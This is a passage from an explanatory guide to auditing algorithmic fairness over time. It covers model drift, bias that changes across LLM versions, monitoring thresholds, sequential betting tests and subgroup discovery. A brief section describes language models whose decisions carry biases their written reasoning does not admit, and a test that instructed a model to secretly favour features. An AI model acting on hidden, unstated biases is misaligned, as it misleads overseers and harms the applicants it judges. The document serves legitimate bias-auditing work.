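Most of the change came from a drop in the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died, which fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The cutoff always flags about 10% of veterans, and the algorithm identified about 48% of true cases in both years, so with fewer true cases, fewer flags were correct. Kolla and colleagues also suspect that changes in the inputs contributed, such as more telehealth and fewer office visits, but retraining the model without those variables didn't reduce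 the drift.

Kolla and colleagues documented a change in performance, but they didn't compare groups, so their figures can't show whether the extra false alarms fell equally on Black and white veterans. There was reason to compare them. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* mentions an analysis, unpublished at the time, suggesting that the CAN model for death within a year identified too few Black veterans as high-risk. That model relies heavily on age, and Black veterans tend to die younger.

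### Property tax in Cook County

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, taxes homes based on values set by its assessor. The assessor revalues a third of the county each year, so a home normally keeps its assessed value for three years. The county used to rely on simple regression models and undocumented manual adjustments. It replaced them with a machine-learning model and richer data, starting with Chicago in 2021, then the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared the results.

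The old system over-assessed cheaper homes. Liu estimates that in Chicago in 2020, the ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 54% higher for a $200,000 home than for a $543,000 home. The new system reduced this difference to about 24%, which could lower the cheaper home's tax bill by about $660 a year. The statistical evidence is moderate because there are only three regions to compare. The p-value is 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis also accounts for neighbourhoods' racial make-up.

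Assessments in the northern suburbs did not clearly improve in 2022, probably because there was less to correct. Their average error was 17%, compared with 40% in Chicago before the change. In the southern suburbs, the assessor had over-assessed cheaper homes about as much as in Chicago, but the new system brought no detectable improvement in 2023.

Changes in house prices explain much of the southern result. Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000, and their market prices then rise to $150,000 and $500,000. Both assessed values are now 80% of the market price, so the disparity has disappeared even though no one changed an assessment. Something similar happened in the southern suburbs between 2017 and 2022, when prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. While the 2017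 values were still in force, the disparity between a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home fell from about 58% to 46%.

Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods then stalled in 2023. The new model had been trained on data from the years of rapid growth, and it overvalued homes where prices had been rising fastest. An auditor would have found a large improvement by examining only Chicago, but none by examining only the south. The north did improve at its next revaluation, in 2025, so even a finding of no improvement can become outdated.

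Some of the measured disparity is a statistical artifact, because a home that happens to sell for less than it is worth looks over-assessed even if the assessment was correct. Home price is also not a protected characteristic. After the change in Chicago, assessments of equally priced homes depended less on the neighbourhood's racial make-up, but Liu is less certain of that result. Liu also can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of the better data and procedures introduced with it.

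The same mechanism could affect any price or score that stays fixed while the market changes, such as an insurance premium. It matters less for a system that assesses each applicant using current information.

### Language models bought as a service

Facchini asked language models from five providers to act as venture capital investors. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

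Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round of the main test. In October 2026 Facchini also tried six pitches on six models, and the preference was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models themselves were less durable. By September 2026 only one of the four from the first round was still available through the same service. The table shows the average extra investment for elite founders, with the standardised effect (the difference divided by the spread of the amounts) in brackets:

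| Model in September 2025 | Elite advantage | What happened to it | Successor in September 2026 | Elite advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | €16,950 (0.47) | Shutdown due January 2027 | GPT-5.6 Sol | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 (0.42) | Retired June 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | €31,421 (0.24) | Withdrawn from the service May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | €75,055 (0.77) |
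| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 (0.23) | Retired May 2026 | Mistral Large 2512 | €19,691 (0.51) |

For OpenAI and Mistral, the advantage in euros and the standardised effect moved in opposite directions. Mistral's newer model gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros, but its investments varied much less, so the standardised effect more than doubled. This is a good reason to report both measures, since an auditor who reported only one could describe the bias as shrinking or growing depending on which they chose.

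DeepSeek's bias shrank in the amounts it awarded but grew in its choice of whom to fund. Among founders who received funding, elite founders' advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403, while the gap in funding rates between elite and other founders grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts again would have reported an improvement.

GPT-4.1's behaviour changed even though its name stayed the same. After a year, its elite advantage had fallen to €12,966, or from 0.47 to 0.37 in standardised terms, and five weeks later it was 0.38. An advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. The nine effects that Facchini measured changed significantly as a group, but no individual change remained significant after correction when the test allowed for the small number of names. It is therefore uncertain which of the effects changed.

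Deployers may get little warning when a provider retires or replaces a model. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a standard model range from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced it in a changelog, which a deployer could easily miss.

The study covers a single kind of decision, and attending an elite university isn't a protected characteristic. Facchini chose this effect because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair. The 2025 responses don't record which model produced them, and Facchini developed the theory after the first two rounds. Each model had only one repeat run, so ordinary variation could explain some changes, such as the rise in Claude Fable 5.1's preference from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. The findings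 about retirement and unannounced changes apply to models that a provider controls. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when to change it.

### Why the direction can outlast the number

Facchini suggests that the models share a preference for elite universities because developers train them on similar data, which reflect how investors behaved in the past. Replacing one model with another trained on similar data doesn't remove this source of the preference. The size of the effect depends on features that vary more between models, such as how widely the investment amounts differ and whether the preference affects the decision to invest or the amount invested.

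The size of a bias matters most when an audit has to meet a threshold. If a screener's impact ratio for women falls from 0.84 to 0.78, the screener is still biased against women, but it no longer passes the four-fifths rule. An employer relying on the earlier audit would be citing an outdated ratio.

The size of a change in bias is harder to measure than its direction. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) simulated audits that compared updated models with the originals on the same people. In some of the simulations, the audits correctly found that a disparity had grown, but their 95% confidence intervals often missed the true size of the increase. Ceross and Zhu say that anyone claiming an update reduced a disparity should state in advance how large a reduction counts and report the results for each group.

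A bias can also disappear or reverse over time. GPT-4.1 lost its preference for French names, and in the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favoured white names while most later models favoured Black ones. An old audit is therefore useful for deciding what to test again, but it can't replace the new tests.

Drift can also help a disadvantaged group, as it did for owners of cheaper homes in the southern suburbs and perhaps for women in Barcelona's job-matching service. If the market or the mix of applicants caused the improvement, the disparity could return just as easily, so the auditor should look for the cause before accepting any claim by the deployer to have fixed the problem.

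## Setting up monitoring and deciding when to raise an alarm

A monitor recalculates a system's disparities as new decisions come in and alerts someone when the disparities grow too large. The auditor and the deployer should agree on the monitor's rules before it starts, because a deployer that sets the threshold after seeing the figures can set it just high enough to avoid an alert.

### Designing the monitor

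Monitoring starts with a baseline. For a résumé screener, this could be each group's selection rate, with a confidence interval, over several months in which the model, the cutoff and the recruiting methods stayed the same. The system may already be unfair at baseline. If women's impact ratio starts at 0.75 and stays there, a monitor that checks only for change will never raise an alarm. The auditor therefore needs one rule for the size of the gap and another for how much it has changed since the baseline.

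Monitoring can use the same groups and measures as the original audit, as long as it reports each group's rate as well as the gap between groups. For every decision, the deployer should log the date, the job, the score, the cutoff, the outcome and the exact version of the model and its instructions. By the time a borrower defaults two years after getting a loan, the lender may have replaced its model twice, and without the version number nobody can tell which model approved the loan.

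The tolerance is the gap that the deployer will accept before somebody has to act. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that statistical tests can pick up changes too small to matter to patients, so the tolerance should depend on the consequences. It is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people. For example, an employer that screens 10,000 women a year and tolerates a gap of five percentage points accepts that 500 more women might have advanced at the men's rate.

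Whether monitoring raises an alarm depends on the limits chosen, as a court settlement with Meta shows. In June 2022 Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discrimination in who saw its housing ads, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta agreed to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see each ad and the people who saw it, and the consultancy Guidehouse checked the results about every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the limits for ads with more than 1,000 views. The difference by sex had to be 10% or less in at least 91.7% of ads, and the difference by estimated race had to be 10% or less in at least 81.0%. From May to August 2024, 95.1% of ads met the limit for sex and 85.5% met it for race, so Meta passed even though about one ad in seven exceeded the limit for race.

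Each alarm should go to a named person who has the authority to pause the system and a deadline for responding. A copy should go to the outside auditor so that the deployer can't quietly ignore the alarm. The recipient first checks for faulty data, then looks for a change in the model, the applicants or the outcomes. The cause isn't always obvious. At Vanderbilt, a model that predicts hospital readmissions began to overestimate them slightly, which could mean that the model had become less accurate or that the hospital was preventing more readmissions.

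The deployer can then send affected cases to human reviewers, return to an earlier version or stop using the system. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that a hospital's licence for a bought model may not allow it to adjust the model, in which case pausing may be the only remedy. The agreed rules should specify what staff will do during a pause, since the manual process may be biased too.

### When to review the system

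A full review takes more work than a monitor's automatic calculations, so the deployer also needs rules for when to hold one:

| Reason for a review | What it catches well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Slow changes that nobody has noticed | Harm that begins and ends between reviews |
| A new model, instruction or cutoff | Sudden changes by the provider or deployer | Changes that nobody announced |
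| A shift in the applicants or the market | Disparities that arise while the model stays the same | Changes in how the model treats similar people |
| A rise in complaints | Harms that the chosen measures leave out | Harm to people who don't know that software assessed them |

Scheduled reviews are the hardest to avoid, because they don't depend on anyone deciding that something looks wrong. But Grok's antisemitic instructions were live for only 16 hours, and a quarterly review would almost certainly have missed them. It is sensible to hold reviews at fixed intervals and add one whenever another trigger occurs. Before a planned model change, the deployer should run the old and new versions on the same cases.

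A shift in the inputs is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't prove anything has gone wrong. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest assigning people to watch for outside changes, such as new clinical guidelines or data standards, that could make a model unreliable. They also point out that the staff who use a tool may notice a failure before the monitor detects it.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

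Suppose an auditor runs an ordinary significance test on each month's new decisions, at the usual 5% level. If the system is fair, each test has a 95% chance of staying quiet. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If an auditor tests a fair system for bias every month at the 5% significance level, using only that month's data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. With weekly tests on each week's data, it is 93%. Running the monthly tests on all the data collected so far lowers the yearly chance to about 20%, because the tests share data. But the chance still rises with every test, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely at the same threshold will eventually flag any fair system.

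If she plans exactly 12 tests, she can run each one at a significance level of 5% ÷ 12, or about 0.4%. If she doesn't know how many she will run, she can start at 2.5% and halve the level for each new test. The total chance of a false alarm then stays below 5%. But the sixth test has a level of only 0.08%, so by the middle of the year she could detect only very large gaps.

### A test that allows constant checking

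A sequential test stays valid however often the auditor looks at the data. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who bets that the system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the system has decided on one person from each group, her wealth changes:

$$\text{new wealth} = \text{old wealth} \times \big[1 + \lambda\,(Y_A - Y_B)\big]$$

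Here $Y_A$ is 1 if the system selects the person from group A and 0 otherwise, and $Y_B$ is the same for group B. The number $\lambda$ (lambda), between −1 and 1, sets the size and direction of the bet. A positive $\lambda$ is a bet that the system favours group A, and a negative $\lambda$ is a bet that it favours group B. The auditor must choose $\lambda$ before seeing the pair, because otherwise she could always bet on the winner.

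She raises the alarm when her wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm she will accept. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the threshold is 20.

If the system is fair, the bets are fair too, so an auditor's wealth rarely reaches 20. Imagine many auditors who each start with 1, bet against fair systems, and stop if they reach 20. Their wins and losses balance, so their average wealth stays at 1, and nobody's wealth can fall below zero. If more than one in 20 of them reached 20, their money alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the auditors bet and however often they check the results.

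### A worked example

Return to the screener that advances 50% of men and 40% of women. The auditor pairs each man with a woman who applied for the same job and sets $\lambda$ at 0.2:

| Result for the pair | Wealth is multiplied by | Chance with rates of 50% and 40% | Chance if both rates are 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the man advances | 1.2 | 30% | 25% |
| Only the woman advances | 0.8 | 20% | 25% |
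| Both advance, or neither does | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

The typical growth per pair with the biased screener is:

$$1.2^{0.30} \times 0.8^{0.20} \approx 1.01$$

At 1% growth per pair, wealth rises from 1 to 20 in roughly 300 pairs. By chance, about a quarter of audits would need more than 390 pairs, and about one in ten more than 600. With the fair screener, typical wealth shrinks by about 1% per pair, though a few lucky runs keep the average at 1.

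A $\lambda$ of 0.2 is the best bet for these selection rates. A bet of 0.5 would lose about 1.7% a pair despite the real bias, because each loss would halve the auditor's wealth and each win would raise it only by half. An auditor who doesn't know the rates in advance can't pick the best bet, so Chugg and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ after every pair with a method called Online Newton Step. The bet starts at zero, moves towards whichever group has been doing better, and changes less as evidence accumulates.

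Learning the bet takes longer. If the results arrive in the expected proportions, Chugg and colleagues' formula for the method's minimum growth guarantees an alarm only by about 2,400 pairs, though the alarm could come much sooner. A simpler option is to put half the starting wealth on a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.2 and half on −0.2. The total wealth would reach 20 after about 370 pairs if either group had a ten-point advantage at these rates. This works well only if the auditor can guess roughly how large a gap to look for.

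Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests sometimes detected bias sooner, but they raised false alarms very often. With the halving correction, they were usually slower than the betting test. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected tests sometimes exceeded their guaranteed limit on false alarms in that experiment, but the betting test did not. The researchers didn't compare the betting test with other sequential tests, so their results don't show that it is the best of them.

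If monitoring stops before an alarm, their full procedure uses a random draw to decide whether to declare the system unfair. An auditor who finished with a wealth of 5 would have a 25% chance of declaring it unfair. The draw keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, but an auditor would struggle to defend a public accusation that depended on it. She can leave out the draw and report the final wealth.

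### Allowing a small gap, and rates that drift

The basic test eventually raises an alarm over any lasting gap, however small. To allow a tolerated gap $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the auditor splits her wealth between two games, one for each direction:

$$1 + \lambda\,(Y_A - Y_B - \varepsilon) \qquad\qquad 1 + \lambda\,(Y_B - Y_A - \varepsilon)$$

She starts each game at 1 and raises the alarm when either reaches $2/\alpha$, or 40. Chugg and colleagues' stated range for $\lambda$ includes negative values, but here $\lambda$ must not fall below zero, because a negative bet would win money from a system whose gap was within the tolerance.

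Allowing a tolerance slows detection considerably. If the screener's true gap is ten points and the tolerance is five, detection takes about 1,450 pairs even with a well-chosen $\lambda$ of 0.1. An auditor who prefers impact ratios can replace the difference with $0.8\,Y_A - Y_B$, whose average is above zero only if group B's ratio is below four-fifths.

The test also works when selection rates change, for example with the season. As long as both groups' rates move together, a fair system will seldom trigger an alarm. But the auditor can lose most of her wealth during a long fair period. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.2, a thousand pairs from the fair screener would typically reduce it from 1 to less than a ten-thousandth. If a ten-point gap then opened, she would need about a thousand more pairs to get back to 1. Learning $\lambda$ reduces this loss, because the bets shrink while the groups do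 equally well.

Another remedy is to start a new monitor every quarter. If each has a threshold of 80, four monitors together keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5%, and a new one would detect the ten-point gap after about 440 pairs. An alarm from any monitor shows that a gap existed at some point, so the auditor should check whether it still exists in recent decisions.

### Small groups and many monitors

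The test can bet only when it has a new person from each group, so the smaller group limits how often it can bet. If a screener handles 400 applicants a month, 20 of them disabled, the test gets 20 pairs a month and would take about 15 months to detect a ten-point gap. Chugg and colleagues' method for unequal groups compares each new member of the smaller group with the average for everyone in the larger group who has arrived since the last comparison. This removes much of the noise, and with a larger bet of about 0.4, the delay falls to around eight months.

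That is still a long time to leave a harmful system running. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals might monitor shared models together, which would give them more patients from each group. The auditor can also run matched-input tests regularly, because she can make as many test cases for a small group as for a large one.

Running many monitors at once brings back the problem of repeated testing, which the auditor can correct by multiplying the threshold by the number of comparisons. With five racial groups, the auditor could choose one as the reference before monitoring starts, compare the other four with it, and raise an alarm when wealth reaches 80 instead of 20. Wealth grows by compounding, so a threshold four times as high takes less than four times as long to reach. Detecting the ten-point gap would take about 440 pairs instead of 300.

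For 1,000 job positions, the threshold would be 20,000, and detecting the same gap in a single position would take about 980 pairs. Few positions attract that many applicants from a minority group. The auditor can instead carry one wealth figure across all positions, as long as she pairs people within the same job. Like the Mantel–Haenszel test, this can miss disparities that favor one group in some jobs and the other group in others.

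### FairMon and other runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks a system while it operates. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly available one for fairness. The user writes a rule, such as one that raises an alert whenever two groups' selection rates differ by more than ten percentage points. FairMon reads decisions from a file or an online feed, plots the rates as they change and marks each violation in red.

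FairMon can calculate rates from the whole history or from a recent period, called a sliding window. If a ten-point gap opens between two groups after 10,000 fair decisions for each, the whole-history gap will reach only five points after another 10,000 for each. A window of the latest 1,000 decisions per group would show the full gap much sooner, but its figures would fluctuate more.

To prevent false alarms in the first days, the tool can pull early estimates towards an expected rate:

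$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{people selected} + \gamma\kappa}{\text{people considered} + \kappa}$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the expected rate, and $\kappa$ (kappa) is the number of imaginary earlier decisions it counts as. If a company hires one of the first five women who apply, the raw rate is 20%. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\kappa$ at 24, the estimate is 13 ÷ 29, or 45%. As more women apply, the imaginary decisions affect the estimate less.

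In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025), these settings produced no alarms for a simulated employer that hired 50% of men and 50% of women. The alarm sounded steadily from about the 85th time point for one that hired 50% of men and 20% of women. That gap is very large, and a smaller one would take longer to detect.

The researchers recommend choosing $\kappa$ and the threshold by simulation. They simulated several ways of assigning students to seminars, including a lottery and a method that kept acceptance rates equal for male and female students. With $\kappa$ at 80 and a threshold of ten points, the lottery triggered 187 times as many alarms as the equalising method. They consider a large difference in alarms between methods desirable, but a lottery gives every applicant for a seminar the same chance, so many of those alarms probably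 reflect luck.

FairMon compares an estimate with a threshold and doesn't guarantee a maximum rate of false alarms over time. It works well for monitoring a system and investigating changes, but a sequential test is a better basis for a formal accusation. Some monitors provide error margins with their estimates. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers margins that hold at all times simultaneously, which an alarm needs if it can sound at any moment, and weaker ones that hold only at a single chosen time.

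Baumeister and colleagues also connected FairMon to the EU's public database of content moderation decisions. In December 2025, Google Play decided more than 90% of its Italian and English cases automatically. The share for German often fell below 80% on weekdays and approached 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer German-speaking moderators were working. The figures don't show which language's users got worse decisions, since automated moderation may be more or less accurate than human moderation. But anyone could do this analysis without asking Google for data.

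### When outcomes arrive late

The deployer knows immediately who its system selected, but it may not know for years whether the decision was right. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records as if they were arriving live, the monitor could not measure false positives for the first two years, because a defendant counted as a false positive only after two years without reoffending. Once results began to arrive, the monitor detected the disparity between Black and white defendants in less than a month.

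Baumeister and colleagues consider two years short compared with how long courts use such tools, but it is a long time for the defendants scored in the meantime. The auditor should monitor selection rates from the first day and look for earlier signs of error, such as missed loan payments before a default. Early outcomes can mislead because, after six months, anyone who had not yet reoffended would count as safe. The auditor should therefore compare people only after equal follow-up periods, and group them by the model version that assessed them.

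### Watching without holding personal data

An outside auditor can run the betting test without receiving anyone's records. Each Monday she fixes $\lambda$ for the week. The deployer pairs male and female applicants by a rule agreed in advance, such as order of arrival. On Friday it reports the number of pairs in which only the man advanced and the number in which only the woman did. If those numbers are 30 and 20 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, she multiplies her wealth by $1.2^{30} \times 0.8^{20}$, or about 2.7. Three such weeks would raise her wealth from 1 to about 20.

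Totals can still reveal something about a person. If only one disabled person applied in a given week, that week's report would disclose their result. The deployer could combine several weeks or add random noise to the figures. Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2026), in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring*, work out how much noise a monitor needs. In their example, a daily report averages the last three days' customer ratings, so each rating affects three reports and needs more noise to hide it. Reports covering periods that don't overlap would reveal less. The paper's main method protects single events, so it could hide one job application but not the pattern of someone who applies every week.

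Cryptography can further limit what the auditor learns. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) describes a method in which the deployer sends one encrypted message per round and the monitor learns only whether the system has broken a rule. A second version also hides the rule from the deployer, so the deployer can't adjust its behaviour to pass. The auditor would still have to ask for more data to investigate an alarm. The method also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, so it doesn't protect against a deployer that submits false records.

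The monitoring of Meta had a similar weakness. Guidehouse had no access to data on individual users and worked from totals for each ad that Meta supplied. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which shows that Meta calculated correctly from those totals. To check the earlier steps, Guidehouse tested Meta's methods on an artificial dataset. The results were sensitive to the confidence threshold the software used when assigning people to a race.

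An auditor who relies on a deployer's totals should keep the right to inspect a random sample of the underlying decisions. She can compare them with the reported totals on the deployer's premises, without taking a copy. Applicants could also keep their decision letters, which would give her records that the deployer can't alter.

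## Finding biases that nobody thought to test for

A monitor that compares men with women won't detect it if a résumé screener starts rejecting people who write informally. An auditor can look for such biases by searching the records for groups that fare unusually badly, having a language model propose possible biases and test for them, or listening to the people who use the system and the people it assesses. Each method turns up false leads, so the auditor needs new evidence before reporting a lead as a bias.

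### Groups hidden inside other groups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a system that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

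An auditor who compares selection rates by race, and then separately by sex, can get an impact ratio of 1 both times even if the system never selects a Black woman.

Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most with few people in them. Allowing any group at all doesn't work either, since Kearns and colleagues point out that every imperfect system is "unfair" to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Auditors therefore have to limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe.

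A learned subgroup search trains a second model to find a rule describing a group that the system treats worse. To look for unequal false positives, the auditor takes the people the system should not have flagged and trains the second model to predict, from their protected characteristics alone, which of them it did flag. If the second model predicts better than chance, its rule describes a group with a high false-positive rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that a fast method that always finds the worst-treated group is unlikely to exist, but ordinary regression worked well in their experiment, which used 18 racial and related characteristics of 1,994 US communities.

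Their measure multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population, so a 20-point gap for 5% of people counts the same as a two-point gap for 50%. This stops tiny groups from dominating the results, but it can hide severe harm to a small minority, so the auditor should also rank the groups by the size of the gap alone.

Decision trees give rules that are easier to read. The "unfairness tree" in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) repeatedly splits patients by characteristics that separate those for whom a clinical risk model performs well from those for whom it performs badly. The paper treats the performance gaps in the final groups as exploratory, because the tree selected those groups for having such gaps.

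A model can treat people who belong to two groups worse than people in either group alone just because two separate biases add up. Suppose a model rates women three points higher than average on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman who gets both increases ends up an overall distance of five points from the average (the square root of 3² + 4²), further than either group alone. Many audits would call this intersectional bias, even though the combination has no effect beyond the two separate biases.

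In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) tested that common criterion on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 combinations and no real interactions. It wrongly flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset. Their alternative predicts each combination from the sum of its separate effects and flags only those that differ from the prediction. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset, though it makes more mistakes when answers are rounded, as on a questionnaire. When they added real interactions to the data, it found 84% of them. They then asked 13 open-weight models about 10,000 invented Indian people, and 3% of the combinations showed an interaction. The strongest interaction in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation.

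Even if two biases simply add together, a Muslim woman who faces both is worse off than someone who faces one. Whether the biases add or interact matters mainly for how to fix them, since a developer can remove additive biases one at a time but has to address an interaction directly.

### Searching without demographic data

Clustering software sorts similar records into groups, so an auditor can use it without knowing anyone's race. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a scandal that was already public. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO scored students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The score depended on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination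 against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

The software began with all the students in one cluster. At each step it split the cluster in which the "high risk" label varied most, until further splits would have made the clusters too small. For the 214,599 students with a score in 2014, it produced three:

| Cluster | Share of students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
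|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The software built these clusters from the three characteristics that determine the score, so it was almost certain to separate high scores from low ones. The evidence of discrimination came from Statistics Netherlands, which supplied totals on migration background. Without those totals, clustering would have given an auditor good reason to ask who the heavily flagged vocational students were, but she would have needed another source to find out.

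Software can also cluster images. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded details such as sex, age, race and other illnesses. It ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters that software found in the same 22,281 test images.

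The model predicted "enlarged" for nearly everyone in the worst cluster, healthy or not. This is less alarming than it looks, because the clustering used the model's own predictions and so may simply have grouped images with that prediction.

In a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 48% among all men and 47% among all severely obese patients. Separate checks by sex and by weight would have missed this. The low detection rate could still be an artefact of the clustering. Testing that would require collecting new X-rays of heavy men, regardless of the model's predictions, and counting how many enlarged hearts it misses.

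The clusters often depended more on how the X-ray was taken, or whether it showed tubes and other devices, than on who the patient was. Some clusters had no explanation. For example, two clusters with many support devices differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts detected, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

### Why a discovered group needs fresh data

Suppose a fair system selects half of all applicants, and an auditor searches 500 separate groups of 100 people. By chance alone, the lowest selection rate among the groups will be about 35%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.7. The next 100 applicants from that group will probably be selected at a rate close to 50%.

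In simulations, Holstege and colleagues also found that clusters differed substantially in the data used to find them, even when the underlying bias was constant. The differences vanished in data the software hadn't seen. They therefore kept back 20% of the Dutch records. In those, the system labelled 49% of the third cluster high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else.

The auditor should split the records into two parts before searching one of them for biases, keeping all of one person's records in the same part. She then writes a rule that defines each group where she suspects bias, tests those groups on the unused part, and corrects for the number of groups she tests. If she searches again after a disappointing result, she needs another set of unused records for the next test.

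### Language models that look for bias

A search of records can only use characteristics that somebody recorded. A language model can read the applications themselves and suggest what else might matter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and lists features that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the audited model's answers.
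2. It writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. Another model throws out ideas whose versions differ in other ways, which removed 42% of them.
3. The audited model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the feature matters, with a correction for the number of ideas.
4. A further model reads the audited model's written reasoning. It drops any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because the researchers wanted biases that models don't admit to.

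The method, run on seven models from 2025, rediscovered biases that people had already found by hand. All of the unstated gender and race biases favoured women and minorities. It also found biases that nobody had listed. For a software job that didn't require Spanish, QwQ-32B invited Spanish speakers to interview four percentage points more often. Three models approved loans 2.1 to 4.8 points more often for applicants described as proficient in English, and two of the three also favoured formal writing. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and mentioned religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed.

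To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour or penalise particular features. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases planted this way and got the direction right each time. It is less consistent when the biases are small. In five repeat runs on one model, it found gender bias every time and the preference for proficient English four times.

An auditor looking for discrimination should leave out the fourth step, because an applicant who loses a place because of her race is harmed even if the model's output openly gives that reason. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unstated biases in admissions, but this was largely because its output openly discusses applicants' demographics.

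### What the auditing model adds of its own

Bias tests written by a model cover only the ideas that the model generates, and they reflect its own associations. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 invent everyday dilemmas based on a US survey of how people spend their time. The model then made the choices while playing people of different races, genders and political views. They collected 506 dilemmas in which the groups chose differently. In one, only 25% of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, while all the other characters did.

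The number 506 is weak evidence of how common such bias is. When a dilemma showed no difference between the groups, GPT-5.4 could write a replacement up to three times, and the researchers didn't correct for the extra attempts. They reran 306 of the dilemmas on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups fell in the same order more than 92% of the time, so the result isn't peculiar to one model's choices. But the other two models received the same dilemmas and characters, so any stereotype that GPT-5.4 had written into them was still there.

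The same question applies to the largest audit of this type, in which Elbouanani and colleagues, whose name-swapping test appeared earlier, used GPT-5.1 to suggest the tasks and write the test sentences. From 1.9 billion data points, they report that models favour left-wing politicians and Western companies, and mark down defence and pharmaceutical firms. Tests on real texts gave similar results, but GPT-5.1 had edited some of those texts to remove identifying details.

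Grading is another weak point. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) warns that a model acting as judge may inherit or amplify biases from its training data. Picking the model that seems least biased as the judge doesn't necessarily help. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model checked a first model's reasoning for errors such as following the crowd or deferring to authority. Kimi-K2.5 was best at resisting several of these errors in its own answers but poor at catching them in Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning. The best checker also varied with the kind of error.

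The auditor should have people write some of the test cases, use another company's model for the rest, and compare the model's grades with human grades for each group separately.

### People who notice something wrong

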